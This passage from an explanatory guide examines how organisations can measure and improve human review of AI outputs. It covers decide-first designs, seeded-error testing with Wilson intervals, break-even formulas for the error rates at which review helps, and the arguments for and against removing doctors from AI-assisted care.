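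The errors a second model can find also depend on the documents it receives. With only the memo, it could detect that 180 days from 2 March do not end on 2 September. It would also need the court's judgment to check what *Marlow* decided, and the complete file and the Act to find the appeal that stopped the 180 days from running. If the lawyer uploads the dismissal letter but forgets the courier's receipt, both models may use 2 March as the start date.

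## Which review procedures catch more errors, and how can an organisation tell?

The lawyer in the previous chapter wrote down a provisional answer before opening the AI-generated memo. An organisation can require this step by having its software hide the memo until the reviewer has entered an answer. Organisations and tool designers also decide what else the reviewer sees, how many cases arrive each day, and whether anyone checks the reviewer's work.

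Making reviewers warier is much easier than making them better at telling wrong output from right. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people answered logic and estimation questions with AI advice. The researchers tried showing a permanent disclaimer, highlighting uncertain words, and giving advice that implied the answer without stating it. All three reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the experiment, but people generally got no better at telling good advice from bad.

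### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing means adding a step to a task that interrupts people before they quickly accept an answer and makes them think the case through. In the best-known form, people must make their own judgment before seeing the AI system's. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

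In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested different ways of presenting AI advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a substitute. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient in three quarters of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

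In cases where the system was wrong, people working without AI picked the right ingredient 49 percent of the time. People who saw the explained suggestion immediately did so 8 percent of the time, and those in the cognitive forcing groups 27 percent. Forcing therefore recovered a little less than half of the lost accuracy. The three versions of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that an initial judgment works better than a delay.

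Over all the meals, people were correct about as often with forcing (57 percent) as without it (56 percent). Those averages imply that when the system was right, forcing lowered their accuracy slightly, from about 72 percent to 67. People also found the forcing versions more complex to use.

Forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations, particularly among participants who don't enjoy thinking hard.

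Requiring written reasons is another form of forcing, with one of the better results. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, had university students write a short proposal for a data analysis, then gave each student eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four were deliberately flawed, for example by citing invented references or recommending irrelevant data. Students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion accepted 65 percent of the flawed ones and 81 percent of the sound ones. Students who also had to justify each decision accepted 41 percent of the flawed ones and 86 percent of the sound ones. By the formula in the first chapter, $d'$ rose from about 0.5 to 1.3, so the students who gave reasons were better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones, not just more suspicious.

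But many of the written reasons were superficial, and the students still accepted two in five flawed suggestions. They also had to write reasons for only eight suggestions, while a reviewer who has to justify two hundred approvals a day will probably start pasting in the same sentence each time.

### Should the clinician or the AI system go first?

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, compared the two orders with 70 US doctors, who diagnosed up to six written cases in an hour. One group gave the case to a customised version of GPT-4 and read its analysis before answering. The other group answered first using ordinary sources, then gave the system both the case and their answer, which they revised after reading its response. The system also compared the two sets of diagnoses and criticised each one.

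| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors' first answers, without AI | 75% |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Letting the doctor go first took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half excluding six doctors who had not followed the instructions.

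These results don't show that the AI-first order catches more errors. The researchers planted no errors, and the system scored higher than the unaided doctors, so following it usually helped. In the doctor-first group, scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the doctor consulted the system and fell in 12. The same count isn't possible for the AI-first group, because those doctors didn't record their judgement before consulting the system.

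The doctor-first order also affected the AI system. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the system's supposedly independent analysis 48 percent of the time when it had already seen them, compared with 3 percent when it had not. The system sometimes followed the doctor even when told to ignore the doctor's answer. This influence makes its analysis much less useful as a second opinion. An organisation can prevent this by having the system produce its analysis from the case alone and hiding that analysis until the doctor has answered.

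*Who Goes First?* (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays and saw an AI system's flags either from the start or only after making a provisional diagnosis. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported the finding 71 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who diagnosed first. Average time per image was almost identical. Those who diagnosed first rarely changed their minds after seeing the flags. They revised 70 of 10,560 judgments, which was about 5 percent of the judgments that conflicted with the flags.

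Among findings on which radiologists usually agree, deciding first raised accuracy from 62 to 66 percent when the AI system was wrong and lowered it from 96 to 94 percent when the system was right. If $e$ is the system's error rate, deciding first raises overall accuracy only when

$$4e > 2(1-e)$$

which means that the system has to be wrong more than a third of the time. The estimates are imprecise, and a hospital may care more about some errors than others. Still, the better the AI system, the more deciding first can cost in rejected good advice.

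Other experiments more clearly favour having people make their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice. *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* reports that physicians diagnosed most accurately when the advice came after their initial diagnosis. They processed the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling correct advice from incorrect. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged defendants in simulated court cases, and wrong AI support did more harm when it came before their own judgment. But in *The Devil's Advocate*, an experiment with 30 specialists diagnosing swallowing disorders from video, deciding first helped in cases of medium difficulty and could reduce performance in hard ones. The paper attributes the reduction to experts resisting a system that contradicts a judgment they have already made.

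Studies in which the AI is always right can't show which review procedures catch more errors. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people two well-known puzzles. People who could try the puzzles alone before consulting ChatGPT got 67 percent right, compared with 49 percent for those who had it from the start. ChatGPT's answers were always correct, and the first group asked for about twice as many of them. Trying first made people use good advice more, but a reviewer of faulty output needs to learn to reject bad advice.

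Deciding before seeing the AI's answer adds more work in some tasks than in others. A radiologist has to look at the scan anyway, but a reviewer would have to read a 300-page record to form an independent view of it. For a record that long, an organisation could ask for a provisional answer to only the most important question, such as whether the client's claim is out of time.

### Traffic lights

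A display can also direct attention to particular outputs. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave six written cases to 72 doctors with AI training, who could choose to consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each recommendation, a confidence rating and a coloured light.

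The rating was the average confidence of three models. According to the plan that Lahore University of Management Sciences registered, these were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so the model that produced the recommendations was also one of the raters. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests, orange if it was higher but below 100 percent, and green at 100 percent.

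The group with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning, with a 95 percent interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be slight or substantial. Because the researchers tested both cues together, the trial can't show how much each contributed. The accuracy figure was the same for every case, so on its own it could only make doctors more or less suspicious in general. Of the two cues, only the rating and its light could help them identify which recommendations to doubt.

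The light may work less well on a model's own errors than on planted ones. In the trial, GPT-5.1 rated recommendations that people had altered. In ordinary use it would rate its own, and the other two models may share its mistakes. A hospital would also need to know how often sound recommendations get a red light, since doctors will spend time on those too. Uncertainty displays can also make people check less, as the chapter on wording showed.

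### Explanations that help with checking

Explanations help when they make checking quicker than doing the task again, as in the maze experiments described earlier. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports similar results from two studies, one in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and another in which 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions, and full explanations reduced it more. In both studies, people could check the explanation directly against the network or text.

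Doctors often have to judge an explanation by its plausibility. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each from a short description and images. Some worked without AI. The others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 as a brief answer, as step-by-step reasoning, or as a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI. The brief answer and the list did not significantly improve it.

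Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures for how often radiologists followed the model only partly support this:

| GPT-4's output | Brief answer | Step-by-step reasoning | List of five (top diagnosis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, sound explanation | 90% | 91% | 88% |
| Right diagnosis, faulty explanation | 81% | 94% | 75% |
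| Wrong diagnosis, faulty explanation | 31% | 30% | 80% |

Radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about as often when it gave step-by-step reasoning as when it gave a brief answer. The reasoning mainly made them more willing to accept right diagnoses, including those with faulty explanations. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80 percent of cases, compared with 75 percent for brief answers). The advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant in cases where all three answer formats were right or all three were wrong, but it remained in an analysis of all cases that adjusted for the model's errors.

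The list did the most harm when it was wrong, perhaps because five named options look like a complete set. The groups' wrong diagnoses came from partly different cases, but that is unlikely to explain the difference between 30 and 80 percent.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on AI advice, reports that explanations showing similar examples or influential features had no effect on appropriate reliance. For AI-generated text, the most useful explanation is probably a link from each claim to the page of the record that supports it, because the reviewer can open the page and check the claim.

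### Training, time and caseload

General training was not enough to protect doctors from flawed advice in the earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Warnings may help a little. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, warnings reduced the bias that non-experts picked up from an AI system in a simulated medical task, whether the system tended to raise false alarms or miss cases.

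Exposing reviewers to failures during training looks more promising than instruction. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner and colleagues, 24 participants used an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated process-control system. Those who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses during training checked its later recommendations more thoroughly. An organisation could have new reviewers practise on past cases that include the AI system's real errors.

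Training can't make up for too little time. In a small 2015 study without AI, Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues had five radiologists read CT scans at their normal speed and at about twice that speed. The radiologists made major misses in 6 of 60 reports at normal speed and 16 of 60 at the faster speed.

Some industries have fixed limits on how long or how much a person may review. EU rules normally allow airport screeners to view a steady flow of X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes, followed by at least 10 minutes away from the images. US laboratory rules allow technicians who examine cervical smears no more than 100 slides a day, spread over at least eight hours, which leaves just under five minutes per slide. When an imaging system picks out the areas to examine, the Food and Drug Administration counts a slide as half if the technician looks only at those areas, but as one and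 a half, more than an unaided reading, if the technician also examines the whole slide.

An organisation can work out its own limit from the time a proper check takes. If checking a summary against the record takes six minutes and a reviewer has six hours a day for it, the limit is 60 summaries a day. If the AI system produces 200 a day, the reviewer has less than two minutes for each, so the organisation needs more reviewers or must decide which summaries can go without a full check.

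### Second readers and AI critics

A second reader helps most when their mistakes differ from the first reader's. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes the usual arrangement in breast screening, in which two radiologists interpret the images independently and a further step settles disagreements. Cases on which the readers agree skip that step. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye images, points out that such a step can correct an AI system's error only if the human readers don't share it.

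In the spreadsheet experiment from the previous chapter, individuals missed 37 percent of the errors and groups of three missed 17 percent. The groups would have missed about 5 percent ($0.37^3 \approx 0.05$) if each member's misses had been independent of the others'.

Adding a second reader may not catch any more errors unless that person checks independently. Linda Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews in a simulated cockpit made about as many errors with an automated aid as people working alone. A second reader should therefore start from the primary evidence, without seeing the first reader's conclusion.

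A second reader doubles the expert time each case takes. Organisations can limit the extra time by reserving second readers for risky cases. In the Swedish breast screening trial mentioned earlier, an AI system's risk score determined whether one radiologist or two read each mammogram, and the reading workload fell by 44 percent.

An AI critic is a model that looks for faults in another model's output. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained one, CriticGPT, on computer code into which people had inserted bugs. People working with it wrote more complete criticisms than people working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than the critic did by itself. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, two models argued for opposite answers to questions about a story that the human judges could not read. The judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with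 60 percent without the debate. However, one of the two models always defended the right answer, which a reviewer of real output can't count on.

Critics cost little to run, but their false alarms take up reviewers' time. In the citation tests described earlier, more than half of the passages GPT-5 flagged contained no planted error. Reviewers can also miss errors that a critic doesn't flag, much as the NHS screening readers missed cancers that the AI system had not marked. It is probably safest for reviewers to do their own check before seeing the criticism, so that they don't check only the flagged passages.

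### Why an override rate proves little

Organisations often cite how often reviewers change the AI system's output as evidence that review works, because it is easy to count. If $e$ is the system's error rate, $D$ the detection rate and $W$ the wrongful override rate, then

$$\text{override rate} = eD + (1-e)W$$

(This assumes that whenever reviewers override a wrong output, they also correct it.) Very different combinations of $e$, $D$ and $W$ give the same override rate. Suppose reviewers override 2 percent of 1,000 outputs:

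| AI error rate | Errors caught | Right outputs spoiled | Overrides | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 of 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 10% | 20 of 100 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| 2% | 0 of 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The first organisation has excellent reviewers, the second has reviewers who catch a fifth of the errors, and in the third, review only does harm. A target for overrides would not help either, because reviewers could meet it by changing correct outputs.

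Approval records have a similar weakness. *The Difference Between an AI Control and a Description of One* (Loring and Baptista, 2026) separates what a policy promises, the mechanism that carries it out, and the evidence that the mechanism worked. A record may show that someone approved an output without showing what they looked at or why they accepted it, and keeping the record for as long as the law requires doesn't add that information.

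### Seeded errors

Airports already use seeded errors to test baggage screeners. In threat image projection, software inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray images of real bags. After the screener reports the item or clears the bag, the software displays a message showing whether they caught or missed the test item.

A hospital could do the same with AI-generated discharge summaries. Suppose it places 60 seeded errors among 3,000 summaries over three months, and its reviewers correct 42. The detection rate is 70 percent. With so few errors, luck makes a considerable difference, so the hospital should also calculate a 95 percent interval. A common method, the Wilson interval, uses the observed rate $\hat p$, the number of seeded errors $n$, and $z = 1.96$:

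$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

If a hospital's reviewers catch 42 of 60 errors planted to test them, the 95 percent confidence interval for their detection rate runs from about 57 to 80 percent. The hospital can be fairly confident that they catch more than half of such errors, but it can't rule out that they miss two in five. Narrowing the interval to 5 percentage points either way would take about 320 planted errors. The interval would be wider if a few reviewers or a few unusual cases accounted for most of the misses.

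Sixty errors are far too few to rank individual reviewers. If ten people share them equally, someone who catches three of six has an interval from 19 to 81 percent. To compare two procedures, the hospital would need about 290 seeded errors under each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement in the catch rate from 70 to 80 percent.

Breaking the result down by kind of error may be more useful than the total:

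| Kind of seeded error | Caught | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 19 of 20 | 95% | 76–99% |
| Unsupported diagnosis | 15 of 20 | 75% | 53–89% |
| Omitted follow-up instruction | 8 of 20 | 40% | 22–61% |

The reviewers in this hypothetical example are good at checking doses but bad at spotting omissions. The hospital could have them list the follow-up instructions from the record before they open the summary.

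Organisations can also use seeding to make a rough estimate of how many genuine errors get through, as software engineers have done since the 1970s. If the reviewers corrected 35 genuine errors in the same three months, and that was 70 percent of the total, the summaries contained about 50 and 15 reached the patients' records. Given the interval for the detection rate, that number could be anywhere from 9 to 26. The estimate also assumes that genuine errors are as easy to find as seeded ones. If the genuine errors were all omissions, a detection rate of 40 percent would mean that more than 50 got through.

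Seeded errors measure only the detection rate. To measure the wrongful override rate, the hospital must also include summaries that experts have confirmed as correct and count how many the reviewers wrongly change.

### What seeding can distort

Seeding makes errors more common. In the example, it raises their number from 50 to 110. People miss fewer errors when errors are more common, so the measured detection rate is probably higher than it would be without the test. This may give the hospital a reason to keep seeding permanently. In 2007 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that short periods in which targets were frequent, with feedback, helped people keep finding rare ones afterwards.

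Artificial errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. A pharmacist would immediately notice a dose changed from "5 mg" to "500 mg", but a language model is more likely to choose a dose that is normal for most patients and wrong for this one. The best source of test errors is the organisation's own collection of real errors that someone discovered later, which can be inserted into new cases. Reviewers may still learn to recognise the tests, for example if the summaries with planted errors all arrive on Monday mornings.

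A seeded error must never reach a patient, so the software has to block the altered summary and restore the correct version even if the reviewer approves the altered one. For some work, such as urgent scans, running the test on closed cases in a separate session would be safer, although reviewers will then know that it is a test.

Reviewers should know that the organisation seeds errors, but not when. If managers use the results to punish individuals, reviewers will have reason to look for the seeded errors and neglect the rest of the work. The punishment would also be largely random, because each person's result would be based on only six errors.

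### Re-reviewing a sample and logging each step

In blind re-review, another expert decides a random sample of finished cases again from the primary evidence, without seeing the AI output or the first decision. This reveals both real errors, including kinds that nobody thought to plant as tests, and correct AI outputs that reviewers wrongly changed. US laboratories must have a second person re-examine at least 10 percent of the cervical smear cases that a technician has classed as negative, although that person usually knows the first result.

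Blind re-review takes a lot of work when few errors remain. If 5 in 1,000 approved summaries still contain a serious error, a random sample of 200 will contain one on average, and has a 37 percent chance of containing none. The organisation can find more errors by sampling risky cases more heavily, but it then needs to correct for this when it estimates the overall error rate. The second expert will sometimes be wrong, so a third person needs to settle disagreements.

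Neither method shows whether the AI system caused a particular mistake. To find out, the organisation needs to log the reviewer's first judgment, the AI output and the final decision. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) used this design in a quiz competition. Human teams agreed on an answer before seeing answers from two AI systems, and could then keep theirs, adopt one of the AI answers or give a new one.

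*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* explains why the first judgment matters. A reviewer who agrees with the AI system may have relied on it, or may have reached the same view alone. The first judgment separates these cases, and the share of answers that people switch to match the AI's is called the switch fraction. Once seeding or re-review has established the right answer, the log can be read as follows:

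| First judgment | AI output | Final decision | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | The reviewer resisted an error |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The AI output probably misled the reviewer |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The error passed, but the reviewer might have made one anyway |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The AI output helped |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The reviewer rejected good advice |

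If most failures fall in the second row, hiding the AI output for longer or requiring reviewers to give reasons might help. If most fall in the third, they may need more training or better evidence, because changing when they see the output won't give them knowledge they lack.

The log's usefulness depends on the first judgments reviewers enter, before they see the AI output. A reviewer can meet this requirement by typing "unclear" every time and then carry on as before. The organisation can detect this by checking how long reviewers spend on the first entry and how often it gives a definite answer.

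## When does mandatory human review improve decisions?

Mandatory review improves accuracy over unreviewed AI output only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. An organisation can work out whether they do if it has measured its reviewers' detection rate and wrongful override rate.

### The break-even point

Write $e$ for the share of AI outputs that are wrong, $d$ for the detection rate and $f$ for the wrongful override rate. The errors left after review are the wrong outputs that reviewers missed and the right outputs that they spoiled, so the final error rate is

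$$e(1-d) + (1-e)f$$

Without review it would be $e$. Review therefore helps only if

$$e\,d > (1-e)\,f$$

which is the same as saying that $e$ must be greater than $f/(d+f)$.

The formula assumes that reviewers replace each error they catch with the right answer. If an organisation also counts errors that its reviewers noticed but replaced with other mistakes, its figure for $d$ will be too high. The formula also assumes that all errors are equally serious.

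Suppose reviewers catch 60 percent of errors and spoil 2 percent of right outputs. In 1,000 decisions:

| AI error rate | Errors before review | Errors caught | Right outputs spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 19 | 39 |
| 1% | 10 | 6 | about 20 | about 24 |

The reviewers are equally good in both cases, but the more accurate system gives them fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs that they could wrongly change. Review does more harm than good when the AI's error rate is below 3.2 percent. A review that helps today could start doing harm after a software update makes the AI more accurate, even if the reviewers perform no worse. Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer.

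### When some errors cost more

If a missed error costs $M$ and a spoiled output costs $S$, review helps when

$$e\,d\,M > (1-e)\,f\,S$$

With an AI error rate of 1 percent, reviewers catch 6 errors and introduce about 20 by changing correct outputs. Review is still worthwhile if each error they catch would have done more than 3.3 times as much harm as each one they introduce. That could easily be true if the AI system's errors are missed cancers and the reviewers' errors are unnecessary follow-up scans.

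The conclusion about the less accurate system can also change. Its reviewers catch 30 errors and spoil 19 correct outputs, so review does more harm than good if a spoiled output does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a missed error. This might happen if most of the system's errors are false alarms and reviewers sometimes dismiss a cancer it correctly flagged. An organisation can reduce the risk by letting reviewers change outputs in only one direction, such as overturning refusals but not approvals.

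Review also takes time. A thousand six-minute checks take 100 hours, which a hospital could spend on patients.

### People with AI compared with AI alone

Many studies test whether people do better with AI than without it. Accuracy can justify mandatory review only if people with AI also do better than the AI system would alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

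The result depended on which of the two was stronger. When people were better at the task than the AI system, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI system was better, adding a person left the combination 0.54 below the system alone. One experiment used an AI system with the same accuracy for two tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
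| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI system. If so, reviewers are most useful on tasks they could have done better than the AI system.

In an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. Only 171 results included the AI system working alone, and in those the combination did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI system alone, by 0.35. Results varied widely between experiments and were better when the person and the AI system handled different parts of a task, although other features of those experiments could explain this. The experiments cover many kinds of joint work,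 so the averages don't measure how well people check finished output.

### Trials with doctors

The first trials with doctors and language models showed a similar pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), where GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, access to the model did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 doctors made decisions about tests and treatment. Those without GPT-4 scored 35.7 percent, while those with it scored 43.0 percent, about the same as GPT-4 alone at 43.7 percent. In the later trial by Everett and colleagues, AI alone again had the highest average score, but its lead over doctors using it could have been due to chance.

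Doctors given a stronger model still scored lower than many AI systems working alone. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025, revised 2026), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues gave 101 US doctors six cases each, based on questions that general doctors had sent to specialists. Each doctor handled two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. The doctors scored higher with AI than without it.

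The chat records help explain why. GPT-5.4 often made appropriate recommendations that the doctors left out of their plans. If the doctors had added all of its recommendations to their own, their plans would have scored higher than either their actual plans or the model's recommendations alone. The doctors therefore knew things the model had not mentioned, but they lost much of the benefit of combining the two.

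Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which penalised plans that left out things such as advice to the patient and follow-up. Doctors usually write short notes and may consider some steps too obvious to mention. However, the instructions explicitly asked for complete plans.

The AI systems made enough errors that review could still be useful. Depending on the model, between 2.9 and 24.6 percent of cases contained a potentially severe error. More than 80 percent of severe errors were omissions, so a reviewer who only checks what the model wrote would miss most of them.

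### When reviewers reject right answers

Two studies report enough detail to calculate $e$, $d$ and $f$. In *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues had 22 endoscopists judge videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues asked 46 doctors in dermatology to answer exam-style questions, then showed them an AI answer with its sources and let them revise their own.

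| | Endoscopy videos | Dermatology questions |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,034 | 736 |
| Wrong without AI | 324 (31%) | 215 (29%) |
| Wrong with AI | 264 (26%) | 128 (17%) |
| AI alone wrong ($e$) | 154 (15%) | 92 (12.5%) |
| Final answer right when AI was wrong ($d$) | 36% | 34% |
| Final answer wrong when AI was right ($f$) | 19% | 10% |
| Break-even AI error rate | 34% | 24% |

In both studies, AI made the doctors more accurate, but they would have made fewer mistakes by always following it. At these rates, the doctors would have been more accurate than the AI only if the endoscopy system had been wrong more than a third of the time, or the dermatology system more than about a quarter of the time.

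The endoscopists made 165 wrong decisions despite correct AI advice. In 154 of them, they kept the wrong answer they had given without AI. Some later told the researchers that the advice "did not feel right".

The dermatology study also shows that links to sources can mislead. Doctors abandoned a right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a cited source supported the AI's wrong answer, compared with 2 of 25 when no source seemed to support it. Sources also helped doctors accept good advice, so removing them would not be an improvement. Reviewers need to check whether a source applies to the patient as well as whether it seems to agree with the answer.

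These rates probably don't carry over directly to mandatory review. The participants gave their own answers with AI advice, whereas someone reviewing a finished report has to change the report to override it. That could lower both $d$ and $f$. More than half of the endoscopy videos showed cancer or its precursors, far more than in ordinary practice. The table also treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad.

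Outside medicine, some judges in bail cases use risk scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court or commit an offence if released. In a 2023 paper, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang estimated that 90 percent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10 percent did better, so an average can hide a few people whose overrides improve decisions. Overrides can also be unfair. Alex Albright found that judges in Kentucky were more likely to override a recommendation of release without cash bail for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

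Other reviewers rarely do harm. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care doctors revised their plans after reading AI recommendations. The revised plans followed accepted practice more closely, and very few of the changes were for the worse. One doctor rejected the AI's advice to start a thyroid medicine before a test had confirmed the diagnosis. More than half of the cases involved hospital or specialist care outside the doctors' usual work, where they had more to gain from the advice. Nine doctors are too few to establish a general rate.

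### The argument for removing the doctor

In August 2026, the health policy expert Ezekiel Emanuel, the investor Vinod Khosla and two co-authors argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that AI alone will probably provide better care than doctors using AI in tasks such as diagnosis and choosing tests. They wrote in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* that people meant to correct the AI's errors are "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". Khosla's firm invests in AI companies, so he has a financial interest in the conclusion.

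The American Medical Association disagreed. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop", citing human connection and clinical judgment (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). The researcher Sumant Ranji objected more specifically, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, that much of the evidence comes from simulated patients and measures steps, such as choosing a test, that may not lead to better health.

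The experiments support Emanuel and Khosla only when an AI system is clearly better than the reviewer at a well-defined task. In those cases, the reviewer tends to make the result worse. But these comparisons mostly use prepared cases, in which someone has already collected the relevant facts. They don't show that patients would do better if nobody examined them or questioned the AI system's conclusions.

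### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, argues that oversight rules can make matters worse even when individual reviewers do no harm. Green (2021) examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms, and argues that people generally cannot do what these policies require and that the policies therefore make flawed algorithms look acceptable without fixing them.

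Suppose a welfare agency wants to use a system that wrongly flags many claimants for fraud. Without a reviewer, the public might insist that the agency fix or abandon the system. If the agency promises that an official will check every flag, that objection becomes much weaker, although the official may catch few of the errors. When the system harms someone, the agency can blame the official, and the company that sold the system can say that the system only gave advice.

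Green would make the agency, not the individual official, responsible for showing that the arrangement is safe. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Reviewers who catch only a third of an algorithm's errors still protect some people from harm, and removing the reviewers would not fix the algorithm. This is a good reason to keep review that passes the break-even test, but it doesn't answer Green's point about adoption. An agency might never have bought the system if it had known that its reviewers would miss two thirds of the errors.

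Another reply is that Green's standard is stricter than the one for officials working without algorithms, who also make mistakes. This objection is fair if the standard leads an agency to reject an algorithm that would have improved its decisions. The agency could address it by comparing officials alone, the algorithm alone, and officials reviewing the algorithm. Public approval also has limits, since a majority may approve a system that mainly harms a minority.

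### Reasons for review besides accuracy

People affected by a decision may want more than the right answer. *Human oversight of AI systems*, published by In Principle, traces the EU AI Act's oversight rules to respect for human autonomy and dignity. On this view, people should have the final say over how AI is used, even where an AI system is better at the task. Proper oversight may slow some systems down or even halt them, according to the article.

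A person facing a refusal may want a hearing, where they can put their case to someone who can change the outcome, and reasons they can understand and challenge. For example, a claimant who lost a benefit after missing an appointment may need to explain that she was in hospital. Even if she loses, she gets an answer to her argument. The error formula leaves out the value of a hearing and reasons, and a reviewer who signs off without contacting her provides neither.

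A reviewer may also know something that the AI system does not. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* gives the example of a two-centimetre nodule that doctors find by chance in a patient's lung. They might order an immediate biopsy if the patient is unlikely to return, a scan first if the patient is reluctant to have a biopsy, or only monitoring if the patient has a short time to live. A doctor who has talked to the patient may know which of these applies. This kind of context improves accuracy, and an organisation can measure its effect by comparing decisions made with and without it. This argument for review is much weaker when the reviewer sees only the file that the AI system has already read.

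Review can also ensure that someone answers for the decision. epocrates, a medical reference service, notes that regulation and liability rules are based on a human supervising, and that there is no payment category for care delivered without a clinician. These are practical reasons to keep a doctor involved for now, but lawmakers could change the rules, for example by making the hospital or the provider answer for automated decisions without requiring anyone to sign each one.

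### Alternatives to reviewing every decision

An organisation can compare its options using the same 1,000 decisions and the same reviewers. The AI gets 1 percent of the decisions wrong, and the reviewers catch 60 percent of its errors but spoil 2 percent of its correct outputs. All the figures behind this table are invented except the two rates from Chanda and colleagues used in the last row.

| Arrangement | Cases a person examines | Wrong final decisions |
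|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 10 |
| Review of every decision | 1,000 | about 24 |
| Review of 100 selected cases that contain 6 of the 10 errors | 100 | about 8 |
| Automated decisions with a right of appeal | 32 | about 9 |
| A person decides and AI checks the decision | 1,000 | about 40, compared with 100 for the person alone |

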